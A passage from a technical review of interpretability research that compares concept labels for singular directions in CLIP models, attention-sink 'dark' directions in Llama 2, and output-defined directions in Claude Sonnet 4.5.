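In both of OpenAI's vision transformers, the top three concepts were "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated". Crabbé and colleagues suggest that these concepts, like "moon bounce" (a brightly colored inflatable castle), all involve regular patterns of holes or colors. Fine-tuning on ImageNet replaced them with concepts for particular places. The researchers interpret this as a change from general textures to more concrete concepts, and compare the textures to the separator tokens where outliers concentrate in language models.

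The pattern is clearest in OpenAI's models. Before any fine-tuning, the top three concepts in the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M were "temple", "courtyard" and "cabana", which are all concrete places. In the DataComp models, no concept reached the 0.9 threshold in the dominant direction, and the best score in the ViT-B/32 was much closer to chance than to that threshold. The most important direction in a robust model therefore does not have to encode a texture or any other concept in Broden.

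### More concepts without more robustness

Crabbé and colleagues also counted how many concepts each model encodes in at least one singular direction. The table gives their counts for the ResNet50 models.

| Training | Effective robustness | Concepts encoded |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI's data | 21 | 507 |
| Same, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 8 | 311 |
| CLIP, CC-12M | 14 | 647 |
| Same, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 7 | 584 |
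| CLIP, YFCC-15M | 7 | 652 |
| Same, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 1 | 602 |
| ImageNet labels | Under 1 | 418 |

When models trained on different datasets are compared, the one that encodes more concepts can be less robust. The YFCC-15M model encodes more concepts than OpenAI's model but has a third of its effective robustness. Even after fine-tuning, when it has almost no effective robustness left, the YFCC-15M model encodes about 100 more concepts than OpenAI's zero-shot model. The number of concepts looked like a sign of robustness at first because fine-tuning lowered both in every case.

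The ImageNet-Captions models also encode many concepts even though they are not robust, so Crabbé and colleagues now link the number of concepts to language supervision rather than robustness. A plausible reason is that captions mention colors, materials and surroundings, whereas an ImageNet label names only one category.

The vision transformers fit this explanation fairly well. The zero-shot ViT-B/16 models encoded 672 to 733 concepts. The ordinary classifier encoded 635, and the YFCC model trained without captions encoded 621, although it was slightly more robust than the classifier. But training on captions doesn't guarantee a high count after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned ViT-B/16 models encoded only 527 to 582 concepts, fewer than the ordinary classifier, which was never trained on captions.

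The number of concepts found also depends on which directions are tested. In OpenAI's zero-shot ResNet50, Crabbé and colleagues found 395 concepts along single coordinates and 507 along the singular directions. In the ViT-B/16, they found 648 and 702. Bau and colleagues had found the opposite in AlexNet, where moving away from the axes removed most of the detected concepts. However, they used random directions, and AlexNet applies a ReLU to each unit of its convolutional layers. CLIP compares its final vectors by their cosine, which gives the coordinates no special role.

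### What a concept label means

In the zero-shot models, singular directions passed the 0.9 threshold for several concepts on average. The average number of concepts per direction ranged from 3.0 in OpenAI's ResNet50 to 16.0 in the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B. It was above 11 for all the vision transformers and below 8 for all the ResNets.

Concepts also recur in many directions. The LAION-2B model has 512 directions with an average of 16 concepts each, which makes about 8,200 matches. It encodes 733 different concepts, so each concept passes the threshold in about 11 directions on average. A label such as "meshed" is therefore only one of many that fit its direction, and it fits many other directions too.

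Crabbé and colleagues conclude that these models are highly polysemantic, reasoning that Broden contains no duplicate concepts, but several of its concepts are nearly duplicates. The top three concepts for OpenAI's ResNet101 include both "moon bounce" and "inflatable bounce game". In another model they include "temple" and "East Asian temple", and in a third "pantry" appears twice, once as a scene and once not. A direction that responds to regular holes would count as encoding both "meshed" and "perforated". A direction is polysemantic only if its concepts are unrelated, so the count exaggerates how common polysemantic directions are, though it could also miss unrelated concepts that Broden doesn't contain.

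Some matches may be accidents, especially for rare concepts. If only five images have a concept and five don't, 8 of the 252 possible ways to arrange the two groups in a ranking have an average precision of at least 0.9, so about 16 of 512 random directions would pass. This risk falls quickly with more images, but a model has hundreds of directions and Broden has more than a thousand concepts, so there are many opportunities for an accidental match. Comparing the counts with those for shuffled labels would show how many matches to expect by accident.

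Even a reliable match shows only that images with the concept have larger projections, not that the model uses the direction to represent the concept. A simple further check is to look at $u_i$, which shows which category scores rise as the projection grows. If a "meshed" direction mainly raised the scores of categories such as chain mail and window screen, the model's behavior would give the label some support.

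Concept labels are thus better for comparing models than for interpreting a single direction. Crabbé and colleagues applied the same test to every model, so the change from textures to places in OpenAI's models is probably a real effect of fine-tuning. It is much less certain that the dominant direction represents "meshed" in particular.

### The weakest output directions in Llama 2

The importance score ranks directions by their effect on the output layer, which is reasonable for a final image vector. But inside a network, a direction can be essential even if it barely affects the output layer, because later blocks use it. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found such directions in Llama 2.

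Researchers often use the logit lens, which applies a language model's output matrix, called the unembedding matrix, to earlier layers to see which words an intermediate representation makes likely. Directions with small singular values in this matrix barely affect the result. Cancedda calls the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values "dark". The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has a width of 5,120, has 256 of them. The direction with the largest singular value closely tracks token frequency, much like the outliers in Pythia-12b that make common words more likely.

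Cancedda expected the dark directions to carry information over long stretches of text without disturbing the next prediction. To test whether they mattered, he divided the singular directions into 20 bands of 5% each, from strongest to weakest. If the columns of $V_k$ are the directions in the $k$ strongest bands, the filter

$$x\;\mapsto\;xV_kV_k^{\top}$$

keeps those directions in a representation $x$ and removes the rest. He applied it either to the output of one feedforward block or to the whole residual stream after one layer, and measured the loss on 405 English texts with 13,268 tokens.

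When he filtered the output of the feedforward block in layer 3 of the 13B model (counting from 0), the loss stayed high until he restored the weakest 5%. This block adds a very large, almost completely dark vector to the first token. The vector stays in the residual stream until the last few layers erase it. The heads use it as an attention sink.

Cancedda confirmed this by replacing the filtered part of each representation with the same part from another text, at the same position and layer. Every text starts with the same special token, so the swap changes every token's representation except the first. Swapping the weakest 5% made no noticeable difference. When he filtered only the first token, restoring the dark directions again reduced the loss sharply. For predicting text, these directions therefore matter mainly on the first token. Their exact content matters little on other tokens,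 at least when the replacement comes from a real text.

The dark vector and the massive activations in Llama 2 are probably the same thing. In the 7B model, Cancedda traces the vector to the feedforward block of layer 1, counting from 0, where Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the extreme values appear. If a vector consists mostly of one or two huge coordinates and is almost completely dark, the output layer must give those coordinates very little weight. Attention heads can then use a massive activation through most of the network while it has little direct effect on the scores.

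### Keeping the sink and removing other directions

Cancedda then built a filter that always keeps the weakest 5% of directions and removes bands just above those. Removing 25% of all directions this way after layer 12 of the 13B model raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74. He describes this increase as small, but it raises perplexity by 31%, from about 11.8 to 15.5.

The effect was easier to see in generated text. Cancedda gave the 13B model a prompt about watching grizzly bears in Alaska and filtered the residual stream after layer 3. The model produced a string of repeated letters and numbers when the filter removed the directions that were weak in both the embedding and unembedding matrices. It wrote a coherent paragraph about grizzly bears when the filter removed 10% of the directions but kept the sink. Based on a few examples, Cancedda suggests that attention heads copy too much from earlier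 tokens without a sink, which would explain the repetition.

These results matter for a suggestion Crabbé and colleagues made in the first version of their paper, that one might prune directions in every layer of CLIP as they did in the last. In the final layer, a direction with a small singular value has almost no effect because no later layer uses it. In earlier layers, removing the same direction could destroy an attention sink. CLIP's vision transformers also have massive activations, so one would need to test pruning in each layer separately.

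In the 13B model, some tokens other than the first also receive a lot of attention. From about layer 13, their representations have unusually large dark components, but these point in almost entirely different directions from the first token's. Cancedda could not determine whether these tokens are additional sinks. He studied only Llama 2 models that had not been instruction-tuned, and the details differ even among those. In the 70B model, for example, two feedforward blocks build the sink vector, and the vector is weak in the unembedding matrix but not in the embedding matrix.

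### Directions defined by what a model can say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) chooses directions by their effect on what the model might say later. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculate how a small change in an intermediate representation would affect that token's score at the current and later positions, averaged over 1,000 texts. This gives one direction per token in each layer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, combinations of a few of these directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in a layer, so neither their size nor kurtosis over coordinates would have singled them out. To test their influence, the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it, and they replaced part of its representation with the corresponding part for another answer. Replacing the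 part along these directions, about 6% to 7% of the concept's variance, put the new answer among the model's top five on 59% of trials. Replacing the remaining 93%, rescaled to the same magnitude, did so on only 5%. Feedforward blocks also amplified these directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. This shows that a direction can be privileged because of its influence on the output, even if it accounts for little of the representation's variance. The method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers consider it an incomplete approximation.
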